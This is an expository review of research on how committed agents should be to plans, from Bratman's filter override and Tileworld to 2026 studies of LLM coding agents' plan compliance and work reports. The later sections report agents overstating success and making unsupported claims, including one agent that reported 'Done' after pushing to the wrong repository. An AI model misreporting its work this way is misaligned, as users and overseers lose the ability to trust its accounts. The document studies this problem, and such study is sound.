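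In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned this idea into a design for an agent. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can concentrate on how to get there, ignore options that would make her miss it, and plan the rest of her day on the assumption that she will go. She loses these benefits if she keeps reconsidering whether to attend, so the plan has to be fairly stable.

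The plan should also be partial, because details about the distant future often turn out to be useless. She may decide to buy a book and leave open how to get to the shop and whether to pay by credit card. Bratman and colleagues point out that a partial plan also rules out fewer options. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan simply to buy the book.

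In their design, new options come from two sources. A means-end reasoner looks for ways to fill in the existing plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the world. A compatibility filter then compares each option with the current plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation, where the agent weighs them against each other. The filter normally discards incompatible ones, but a second mechanism, the filter override, checks the same options for signs that one is important enough to consider anyway. If it finds such signs, the agent deliberates about whether to keep its plan or change it. The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, and let some conflicts through.

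Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an option incompatible with its plan triggers the override and makes it reconsider, and bold when the option does not. Both caution and boldness can be mistakes. In their example, a robot called Rosie sets out to repair a computer terminal with a blank display and brings a new picture tube, expecting to replace the old one.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was it worth it? |
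|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it saves an expensive tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, the plan stays the same |
| A different spare tube, worse than the new one | Carries on | Yes |
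| A spare tube that is slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | No, a quick comparison would have paid |
| A spare tube that is slightly better but slow to compare | Carries on | Yes, Rosie has more important work to do |

In the last case Rosie ignores a better option, but Bratman and colleagues say this is no criticism of the design. So a missed opportunity isn't enough to show over-commitment without knowing how much effort the agent would have needed to consider the alternative. In the contrast knob case, Rosie should clearly change the plan because the gain is large and the choice is easy.

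No override can get every case right. An agent that deliberated only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change would already have to know the result, and could then change its plan without deliberating. A designer who makes the override less sensitive to avoid wasted deliberation will also make the agent miss more opportunities. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, raising the threshold when it notices too much fruitless deliberation and lowering it when it notices too many missed opportunities.

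The filter and the override can only act on options that another part of the system has proposed. Suchman's copier would have had trouble proposing any, because its program could not detect the missing pages. Bratman and colleagues list proposing new options when the world changes among the problems their design does not solve.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced the Tileworld in 1990 to test such designs. It is a simulated grid on which an agent moves tiles, avoids obstacles and scores points by filling holes. Objects appear and disappear while the agent is thinking or moving, at a rate the experimenter sets. An agent may therefore carry a tile most of the way to a hole and find that the hole has gone, or that a more valuable one has opened nearby.

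David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld in 1991 to compare degrees of commitment. Their bold agent finished its current plan before it reconsidered, while their cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. Both agents followed fixed policies, whereas Bratman and colleagues use "bold" and "cautious" to describe an agent's response to a particular option. Kinny and Georgeff measured effectiveness, the agent's score as a share of the highest score possible. The bold agent was more effective when planning was slow, and the cautious agent was more effective when planning was fast and the world changed quickly.

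Pollack reports a larger experiment in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. In the original Tileworld, agents had little to deliberate about, because filling holes was the only kind of goal and the score for a hole didn't depend on how the agent filled it. Pollack gave the tiles and holes shapes, with extra points for a match. She also let agents build stockpiles and carry several tiles at once, which used fuel faster. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running each combination 51 times for a total of 7,854 trials. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, and the agent took one tick to move one unit of distance. The least committed agent always stopped to consider the changes it perceived, while the most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

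More committed agents tended to do better. The difference between the most and least committed agents was "not enormous", but it was statistically significant at nine of the 11 rates of change. It was clearest at level 20 on a scale from 1 to 60, where the t-statistic, which compares the size of a difference with the random variation around it, was 7.0. The t-statistic was 1.1 in the slowest world and 0.7 in the fastest, too low to rule out chance. Scores in the slowest world varied widely because an agent sometimes had the chance to complete every task. In the fastest world, both agents completed so few tasks that their scores hardly differed.

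As the rate of change rose, the advantage of commitment grew, peaked and then shrank. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects of filtering out options, which saves the agent time but makes it miss some good opportunities. In a slow world, few options appear and the agent usually has time to consider them, so filtering saves little. In a faster world, more options appear and there is less time to consider them, so an agent that keeps stopping to think falls behind. But agents also finish a smaller share of their tasks in a faster world, so each good opportunity they filter out matters more. Past the peak, these missed opportunities offset more of the benefit of saving time.

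In some of Kinny and Georgeff's worlds the cautious agent overtook the bold one, but Pollack never saw this happen. One possible reason is that her experiment varied the rate of change and the degree of commitment but not the time deliberation took. Another is that her most committed agent still reconsidered occasionally, so it could notice some good options. She also found that raising or lowering commitment beyond a certain point made no further difference.

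The right degree of commitment therefore depends on the environment and on what the agent loses by stopping to think. For an LLM agent, these two factors can favor different choices. A coding agent often works on files that nobody else is editing, so its plan goes out of date slowly, and it can usually stop to think and lose only time and computation. The agent booking a restaurant for Friday works in an environment that changes faster, because someone else may take the table while it compares reviews.

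## Coding agents given a plan to follow

When a coding agent repairs a bug, most of its surprises come from misunderstanding the code. It also tends to start with a plan someone else wrote. In *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do with such a plan. The study, whose companion website is titled *From Plan to Action*, covers 16,991 trajectories, each a record, in order, of an agent's actions and observations in one run.

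The agents all used SWE-agent, a scaffold with tools for viewing files, editing code and running commands. Its prompt gives them a standard plan with four phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the files that bear on the problem.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the application code to fix the bug.
4. Validation: run the reproduction test again and write further tests to check the patch.

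SWE-agent does not enforce this plan. Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small model specialised in coding. The agents worked on 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. An agent solves an issue if its final patch passes the benchmark's tests, which include tests the agent never sees.

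The same agents then worked under seven other settings. One had no plan. Two each left out a step, reproduction in one and validation in the other. Another two each added a step. One of these had agents run the project's existing tests at the start and end, and the other had them write a summary of the changes. The sixth setting put the patch before reproduction, and the seventh repeated the standard plan every five steps.

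### Measuring compliance

Comparing a run with its plan requires assigning each action to a phase. The method for doing this comes from *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Two of the researchers and GPT-5 independently assigned commands to phases, and the two researchers settled any disagreements. Some commands fit only one phase. For the rest, a program checks whether the file is a test file and whether the agent has already edited the application code. For example, running a Python script counts as validation if the agent has already made its first patch, and as locating the bug otherwise. The 2026 study divides locating the bug into navigation and reproduction.

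This turns each run into a sequence of letters such as N, R, P, V, from which Liu and colleagues calculate three scores:

- Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once.
- Order compliance uses the step at which each phase first appears. It is the size of the largest group of phases that appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Phase fidelity is the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined. An agent that adds one phase to a four-phase plan scores 4/5.

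The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

In one of the paper's examples, an agent wrote reproduction scripts from step 1, started navigating at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. It covered all four planned phases and added no others, so its phase compliance and fidelity are both 1. Reproduction, patch and validation appeared in the planned order, but navigation came too late, so its order compliance is 3/4. The overall score is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91.

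Another agent navigated for three steps, wrote a patch and submitted it. The agent covered two of the four phases, so its phase compliance is 1/2. Those two were in the right order, but the formula divides by four, so order compliance is also 1/2. The skipped phases therefore lower the overall score twice. Fidelity is 1, and the overall score is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63. Neither agent solved its issue.

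The scores depend only on which phases appear and when each first appears, so they can't measure over-commitment. An agent could go through the four phases in order, spend another forty steps patching and retesting to satisfy a mistaken test, and still score a perfect 1.

### Compliance and success

The four models departed from the standard plan in different ways, and DeepSeek-R1 complied with it least. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others, mainly running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini also ran existing tests. It often skipped the reproduction phase on easy issues but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 almost never did anything outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but it often skipped phases or changed their order.

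The first of the five predictions is that competent agents routinely depart from their plans, and that how much they depart is only weakly related to whether they succeed. The agents did depart routinely. Compliance was significantly higher on solved issues for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032), but there was no reliable difference for DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60) or GPT-5 mini (p = 0.285). GPT-5 mini's compliance was slightly higher on the issues it failed, probably because it kept to the plan when an issue was hard.

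When Liu and colleagues removed a phase and scored agents against the shorter plan, average compliance hardly differed between solved and unsolved issues, except for DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | No reproduction: solved | No reproduction: unsolved | No validation: solved | No validation: unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
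| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Devstral-small | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Under these plans, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the scaffold could not run, and the run ended after repeated errors. A run that ends early never reaches the later phases, so the model's low compliance is partly a result of the failure rather than its cause. The same may be true of some failed runs by other models.

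These results mostly support the first prediction. Only the significant differences for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 fit the rival view that agents fail more often when they depart from a good plan.

### Removing the plan, or part of it

All four models solved fewer issues without a plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose runs still looked much like the standard plan. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, especially R1, even though they had followed the plan less closely when they had it. Without it, they mostly found a file, patched it and stopped. This fits Agre and Chapman's view that a plan can help an agent decide what to do without determining its actions.

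Agents could do worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. The success of Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fell only slightly when they had no plan, but it fell notably when the plan omitted only the reproduction phase. The trajectories suggest this is because both models reproduced the bug less often with that plan than with no plan, as if the omission were an instruction to skip the phase. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan omitted validation, because it relied on that phase to catch bad patches before submitting them.

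Suchman thought a plan could safely leave things out because the person using it would fill them in. These agents filled in some of what was missing, but less than they did with no plan. Unlike a bare request to fix the bug, a plan that lists three specific phases may imply that the list is complete.

DeepSeek-R1's failures are poor evidence for this finding about incomplete plans, because they probably reflect a general sensitivity to changes in its prompt. The model produced malformed tool calls on 349 issues when the plan omitted reproduction, and on 413 when the plan merely asked for a summary at the end. Asking for a summary made almost no difference to the other models.

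Adding a sensible phase to the plan could also reduce the number of issues solved, as it did for DeepSeek-V3 when the plan told agents to begin by running the project's existing tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long test output led the model to focus on setting up the test environment instead of on the bug. The added phase hardly affected Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran these tests without being told to.

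### The wrong test

The models solved fewer issues overall without the plan, but each also solved some that it had failed with the plan. Liu and colleagues allowed for random variation, inspected the remaining cases, and found the same pattern in all four models. The plan told the agent to reproduce the bug first, and the agent wrote a test that expected the wrong behaviour. It then patched the code, ran the test, saw it fail and patched again, without succeeding. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

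This is the study's clearest sign of over-commitment. The test can fail even when the code is right, unlike the copier's paper sensor, which caused trouble by registering success when pages were missing. The agent receives plenty of error messages, but they are all about the patch, and the standard plan has no step for asking whether the test itself is correct.

Repeated failure does not prove that the test is wrong, however, because a bad patch would also fail a correct test. An agent that abandoned its test after two or three failures would sometimes abandon a good one. To show that an agent over-committed in a particular run, one would need to show that it had seen evidence against the test, such as a passage in the bug report that contradicted it. The published summary of these cases does not include that detail.

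There were also not many of them:

| Model | Solved only without the plan | Remaining after repetition | Mixed results in three runs with the plan | Remaining cases expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 4 | about 175 | about 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 7 | about 210 | about 18 |
| Devstral-small | 28 | 16 | about 190 | about 16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 4 | about 100 | about 8 |

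Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and kept only the issues on which a model always succeeded or always failed, which reduced the total from 96 to 31. The last column is a rough estimate of how many cases luck alone could still produce. It assumes that every issue with an uncertain outcome had even odds of success in any run, with or without the plan. Three runs on such an issue would give mixed results three-quarters of the time, so Devstral-small's roughly 190 mixed results imply about 250 such issues. One in sixteen of these, or about 16, would fail three times with the plan and then succeed in a fourth run without it.

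Real odds vary from issue to issue, and the estimate assumes only one run per issue without the plan. Liu and colleagues write that they repeated each experiment three times, but they describe the repeats in detail only for the standard plan. If they counted only issues that a model solved every time without the plan, luck would explain far fewer of the failures with the plan. Otherwise the numbers alone are weak evidence that the plan did harm, and the claim depends on what the researchers saw in the trajectories.

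Some turnover of this kind is normal. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to write new test files while repairing the same 500 issues. The model solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved.

Liu and colleagues also point out that a model may have seen the fix for a public bug during training, so it could produce the right patch from memory without a plan. That would make its success less impressive, but the wrong test would still have stopped it from using what it knew.

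Models have continued to write tests like these. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran tests written by newer models on 82,579 patches whose correctness they already knew from the benchmarks' own tests. On average, the tests written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted only 50.2% of correct patches, and those by Claude Fable 5.1 accepted 62.2%. One GPT-5.6-sol test, for the web server Caddy, rejected a correct patch because it required an error when a setting was empty, which the bug report had not asked for. Lu and colleagues left out bugs that models could easily reproduce, so acceptance rates would probably be higher in ordinary work. They did not study whether agents keep patching after such a rejection.

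A mistaken test can also let an agent stop too soon. In a study described in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed generated tests failed the benchmark's hidden evaluation, as did 58 of 176 from GPT-4o. If a model misreads the bug report, it may put the same mistake into both the patch and the test.

Committing to a test can still be useful. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes a test, the scaffold prevents any changes to it, and a second agent revises the code until the test passes. The second agent is more tightly bound to the test than any of the agents in Liu and colleagues' study, yet the results supported using fixed tests to guide repairs. The outcome seems to depend on whether the test is right, and having a separate agent write it may help prevent the same misreading of the bug from affecting both the test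 and the code.

### Trained habits

Liu and colleagues think the written plan competes with workflows that the models learned in training. *SERA* (2026) explains how a model could learn such a workflow. Developers train coding agents on trajectories, either recorded from other agents' runs or generated during reinforcement learning. If the agents in successful runs usually reproduced the bug before patching it, a model trained on those runs could learn to do the same even without a plan in its prompt.

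The reordered plan, which put the patch before the reproduction test, provides some evidence for this. DeepSeek-V3, which seldom reproduced bugs on its own, often followed the plan and went straight from navigation to the patch. It solved 196 issues instead of 191, but the difference disappeared once Liu and colleagues allowed for random variation. Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first and solved somewhat fewer issues than with the standard plan.

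The researchers interpret this as agents preferring an order that works better for them. But Devstral-small reproduced the bug first whether it had the standard plan, no plan or a plan that said to do it later. A person using a plan as a resource would depart from it for reasons that vary with the circumstances, as GPT-5 mini did when it skipped reproduction on easy issues. Devstral-small's behaviour looks more like following a different plan that it had learned earlier. An agent that departs from the written plan is therefore not necessarily responding to its situation.

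Chen and colleagues found a similar conflict when they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write any new test files or scripts. The instruction mostly worked, but the model still wrote test files on 151 of the 500 issues, down from 488 before.

An LLM agent can have both a written plan and a trained workflow for the same decision. Neither side of the older dispute described such an agent. Pengi comes closest, but it had no written plan that could conflict with its built-in routines. Navlab used both a trained network and a map, but for different decisions. Suchman and her critics argued over how much the plan and the situation each contribute to an action. Training adds a third influence, which can be as insensitive to circumstances as any plan.

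The evidence for trained workflows is still indirect, because Liu and colleagues did not train any models. Part of the standard order is also unavoidable, since an agent must find a file before patching it. A model could have learned the rest from ordinary writing about software. A better test would train copies of one model on trajectories with different workflows, then give each copy the same written plan.

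### Reminders and harder issues

An agent might also depart from its plan because the plan has become a small part of a long context filled with file contents and error messages. To test this, Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps, and all four models solved more issues. The researchers say the reminders stopped agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories.

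But compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others, so closer adherence to the phases can't be the whole explanation. Reminding the agents of the bug report might have worked just as well, but the study did not include that comparison. The result suggests that these agents lost track of their task more often than they followed the plan too rigidly, because a reminder to reproduce the bug and validate the fix would be little use to an agent that was already doing both with a wrong test.

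A warning that responds to what the agent is doing might help more. Liu and colleagues (2025) monitored runs for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions. When the monitor found any, it sent the agent a diagnosis and sometimes undid its recent steps. On 86 issues where the agents had run into trouble every time, the trouble disappeared in 94.1% of cases, and the solve rate rose by 11.9% on average. Such a monitor could detect a cycle of patching and failing the same test, but it would still have to determine whether the test or the patch was at fault.

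Liu and colleagues repeated their main experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose issues are less likely to be in the models' training data. The models solved almost none of its 266 Python issues, so the researchers kept the 31 that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. Compliance was 13% lower on average across the settings. Agents soon gave up on writing reproduction tests and used existing tests to check their patches. The DeepSeek models often went back and forth between navigation and patching and never reached validation.

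The researchers suggest that the agents had partly memorised how to work on the more familiar benchmark, but harder issues could produce the same change. The choice of issues also favours the standard plan, because all 31 had already been solved with it.

The four models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. DeepSeek-V3 solved 191 issues, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 372 in the simpler scaffold that Chen and colleagues used, and newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.5. Stronger models may depend less on any particular phase. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on only 12 of the 500 issues when left to decide and on 478 when Chen and colleagues asked for them, but it solved 359 issues both times.

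## Coding agents' own plans and their reports afterwards

The agents in Liu and colleagues' experiments worked from a plan supplied in their prompt, but in everyday use coding agents also write their own plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such plans with the agents' logs and final reports to test Suchman's claims that people routinely depart from their plans and that their accounts afterwards make the action look more planned than it was.

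Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, from a public collection of logs of developers using agents on real projects. The developers had installed a tool that saves each session alongside the code, and had agreed to make the logs public, according to *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Of the 5,851 sessions, 82.9% used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

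### Three records of each session

Each session can leave a plan, a log and a report. The plan is everything the agent writes about what it will do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took it from the agent's to-do list, if there was one, and from messages containing a numbered list or a phrase such as "I'll" or "let me". A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the steps in these messages. The log is the sequence of tool calls. The report is the agent's last message to the developer, which the same model split into separate claims.

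To compare the three, the researchers turned each into a sequence of six action types:

- READ: opening or searching files
- WRITE: creating or editing files
- EXECUTE: running commands, tests or builds
- NETWORK: fetching something from elsewhere
- ORCHESTRATE: updating a to-do list or delegating to another agent
- OTHER: anything else

A tool call's type comes from the tool's name and the command, while the type of a planned step or claim comes from its wording.

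Suppose an agent is repairing a login page and leaves these records:

| Record | Content | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Look up the documentation online, read the login code, edit it, run the tests | NETWORK, READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log | Opens two files, edits one, reopens it, edits it again | READ, READ, WRITE, READ, WRITE |
| Report | "I checked the documentation, changed the login code and ran the tests" | NETWORK, WRITE, EXECUTE |

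Divergence measures how much of the plan is missing from the log:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the plan, L is the log and |P| is the number of steps in the plan. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of types that occurs in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that series is READ, WRITE, so divergence is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. An agent that does everything it planned in the planned order scores 0, even if it also does many other things.

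### How far agents departed from their plans

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover both a plan and a log from 2,646 sessions. Divergence scores averaged 0.357 and ranged from 0 to 1. They report that agents abandoned 27.7% of planned steps on average, but they define this as the share of planned action types that the agent never executed. By that definition, an agent that planned two edits and made only one may count as having abandoned nothing.

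How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether a developer later changed or removed its code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). This fits the first prediction, that competent agents often depart from their plans without failing, and agrees with most of the results for agents that had a plan in their prompt.

The result is only as reliable as the divergence score, which probably misses many departures from the plan. There are so few action types, and the logs are so long, that a plan can match a log by chance. The median plan had six steps and the median log had 59 actions. If a six-step plan involves only reading, writing and executing, and a 59-action log contains those three types at random and equally often, the log will contain the whole plan in order more than 99.9% of the time. Real logs are not random, and half are shorter than that. Even so,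 an agent could drop its plan and do something quite different without raising its score, as long as it still read, wrote and executed. The paper does not report the divergence between each plan and the log of an unrelated session, which would be a useful baseline.

One of the paper's examples shows how loosely a planned step can be matched to an action. In it, an agent reported that all tests passed, but every action labelled EXECUTE in its log was a text search through the test files. If the agent had planned to run the tests, any of those searches would have counted as running them.

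The plan also includes many intentions the agent could hardly fail to carry out. An agent in a ReAct loop may write "let me check the settings file" and open the file in its next action. The method counts this as a planned step, though it is closer to a description of the next action.

Other errors raise the measured divergence. The researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand and found 33 that the agent had not stated, and an agent may never carry out a step it did not plan. Developers also change plans. Claude Code has a tool for leaving its planning mode. Baumann and colleagues found that this tool made up only 0.1% of all tool calls in the larger second release of the collection, but was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. If the developer rejects a plan at that point, the discarded steps may count as departures by the agent.

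Because there are errors in both directions, the mean of 0.357 is not a reliable estimate of how often agents leave their plans. The odds ratio is also weaker evidence than its interval suggests, because a noisy measure of departure can hide a real link with failure. Some of the worst failures are also missing from the data because, as Baumann and colleagues point out, the session log never reaches the public collection if a developer gives up on an agent's work entirely.

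Users do sometimes treat a departure as a failure. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of problems people report when they delegate work to agents, classed 763 posts (11.5%) as complaints that the agent had deviated from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. This need not contradict the odds ratio, because a developer may object to a departure when it happens and have the agent correct it before saving the code.

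### Do reports drift back towards the plan?

Suchman, drawing on the philosopher George Herbert Mead, groups plans with later accounts because both represent action and neither is the action itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's repair index measures whether a report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

repair index = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

R is the report and |R| is the number of claims in it. In the login example, all three claims occur in the plan in the same order, but only WRITE matches the log, so the index is 3/3 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the agent had reported only reading and editing the code, both terms would be 1 and the index would be 0. If it had reported editing the code, rereading it and editing it again, the index would be 2/3 − 1, or about −0.33.

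In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive index, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose the further agents departed from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The median was negative in sessions where agents had followed their plans exactly and clearly positive where they had departed furthest. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards the plan in proportion to how far the agent has departed from it, as Suchman's account would suggest.

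Part of this correlation is built into the formulas. The paper does not make this observation, but the argument takes two lines:

1. If divergence is 0, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any series shared by the report and the plan also occurs in the log, and LCS(R, P) ≤ LCS(R, L).
2. The repair index therefore cannot be above 0, whatever the report contains.

The same reasoning puts a ceiling on the index at other levels of divergence. Each planned step that is missing from the match with the log can raise the highest possible index by 1/|R|. For a plan of six steps and a report of four claims, the ceiling is 0.25 with one step missing and 0.5 with two. Because the ceiling rises with divergence and the lowest possible score does not, some positive correlation would be likely even if agents ignored their plans when writing their reports. The relationship barely changed when the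 researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but controlling for length does not remove the ceiling.

Labeling errors could add to the correlation between divergence and the repair index. Action types come from the wording of plans and reports, but from tool names and commands in logs. Suppose an agent plans to "tidy up the login page", edits the page, and reports that it tidied up the login page. If the wording rule labels both phrases OTHER and the edit is labeled WRITE in the log, the planned step seems to be missing from the log and the report seems to match only the plan. Divergence and the repair index both go up, although the agent did what it planned and reported it accurately.

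A fairer test would pair each session with a report from a different session and recalculate the correlation. If it stayed close to 0.55, the formulas and labels would explain most of the original correlation. If the original correlation were higher than the recalculated one, the difference would be better evidence that reports lean towards plans.

### The check that failed

The researchers had also hoped to measure how often reports made claims that the log did not support. Simple rules matched some claims to the log, for example by file name, and a language model judged the rest. To check the model, the researchers judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model found support for 67% of them, but the hand check found support for only 36%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement.

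Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the figure of 35.3% of claims lacking support, which they describe as a lower bound because the model was lenient. The extraction of planned steps passed its own check, with an F1 score of 0.814 against a threshold of 0.75 that they had set in advance. The F1 score combines the share of extracted steps that were real with the share of real steps that the model found.

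In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) later checked 435 reports from the same collection by hand. One researcher compared the reports with the records of the work that preceded them, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Their accuracy figures for an automatic detector imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were false or unsupported. That is well below the supposed lower bound of 35.3%, though the two studies used different standards. Yang and colleagues set aside claims that the records could not settle, whereas the earlier check tested only whether some action in the log supported the claim.

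### What reports leave out and get wrong

On average, a report mentioned only about one in eleven of the actions in its session. Some omissions are unavoidable, since the median report had four claims. The figure also comes from comparing the whole session's log with only the agent's last message. The first release of *SWE-chat* contains about ten user prompts per session, so the agent may have reported much of the work in earlier messages.

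Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, avoided this problem by including all the reports up to a given point. They asked a language model questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. It answered 52.0% of them correctly when given the reports and the user's instructions, and 92.7% when given the full record. The agents answered 93.6% correctly when asked, so they had left out information they could have supplied. In one case, an agent had found that its change could cause a server error for some users after a password change, but its reports did not explain when the error would occur.

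Suchman wrote that accounts leave out the improvising, so reports should omit unplanned actions more often than planned ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched claims to individual actions and could have compared the two rates, but they report only the total. That comparison would test Suchman's claim more directly than the repair index does.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. The agent had overstated what its work achieved in 69.3% of cases, and had misreported which actions it took or when in only 3.8%. Users may be less likely to notice misreported actions or timing. Still, if agents seldom claim actions they did not take, mislabelled steps may account for many of the positive scores on the repair index.

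An overstated success can still make the work look closer to the plan than it was. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the project's main repository, while the user's pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. Sorting the agent's actions into the six types would not reveal a discrepancy, because a push to the wrong place is still EXECUTE. The agent carried out the intended step on the wrong object, which is the kind of failure the fourth prediction describes, but reported the intended result.

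Inaccurate reports may make up a growing share of users' complaints about coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done, and found inaccurate reporting in 22.58% of them. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while objections as a whole became less frequent.

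### Why divergence cannot show over-commitment

None of these studies records when an agent should have dropped its plan. Suppose the agent repairing the login page reads the code and finds good evidence that the fault is in the database. If it edits the login code anyway and completes every planned step, its divergence is 0, the same as for an agent whose plan was right. If it switches to the database, its divergence may rise, as it may for an agent that strays from a good plan. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to read the log and mark when the agent first had good evidence that its plan was wrong.

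Complaints can't substitute for this. *Babysitting AI Agents* classed only 35 posts, or 0.5%, as failures to adapt when circumstances changed, compared with the 763 about departures. But users can easily see an agent leave a plan they approved, whereas they can notice that it should have left the plan only if they know what it found along the way.

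## Plans offered as advice compared with plans enforced by software

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Subba Reddy Oota and colleagues gave the same models the same tasks without a plan, with a plan as advice, and with an enforced plan. Their results are the strongest evidence so far against letting agents treat plans loosely. Enforcing a plan raised one model's success from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. But the agents that gained most also had other advantages, and their instructions let them ignore individual steps of the plans the scaffold was supposed to enforce.

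### Three conditions and four kinds of plan

The first two conditions use the same ReAct loop, with the model's own plan added to the prompt in the second. In the third, the model names the kind of plan it thinks the task needs, and the scaffold passes the task to the matching executor. The model can choose from four:

- Predefined: a planner lists all the steps at the start. The scaffold hands them to the model one at a time and never changes the list.
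- Sequential: the scaffold also hands over one step at a time, but after each step a replanner can revise the rest of the list.
- Hierarchical: the model divides the task into subgoals and divides those again, down to single actions, which it then carries out in order.
- Search: the planner proposes up to four different plans. The scaffold tries each one from a fresh start, and a language model picks the best attempt using a checklist written from the task description alone.

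Oota and colleagues ran three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on tasks from four benchmarks. ALFWorld has 134 household tasks in a text simulation, such as heating a tomato and putting it in the bin. WebArena (204 tasks) and Mind2Web (1,341) involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 software issues. The researchers set a limit of 24 actions in the environment on every benchmark and repeated their main experiments with three random seeds.

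### How often the ReAct loop kept to its plan

A rule-based verifier compared each plan in the second condition with the log. It counted the plan's structure as kept only if every step that called for an action matched something the agent did, in the planned order, though the agent could do other things in between. This test is stricter than the divergence score Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich applied to real coding sessions, because it checks the object of an action as well as its type.

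Depending on the model, agents kept the plan's structure in 22–27% of runs on ALFWorld, 28–45% on Mind2Web, 12–25% on SWE-bench and 42–68% on WebArena. They kept it less often when the plan was longer. On ALFWorld, they kept the structure of 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

Part of this decline is expected because longer plans have more steps at which an agent can fail. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete a five-step plan 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. DeepSeek's decline on ALFWorld was about this steep, while Qwen's and Gemma's were steeper. An agent also failed the test if it used up its 24 actions before the last step, even if it had followed the plan until then.

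Both the verifier's judgments and people's are uncertain. Two people who checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.35), and the verifier agreed with each of them about as well (kappa 0.31 and 0.34). Agre and Chapman expected more agreement than this from viewers of their video game tapes.

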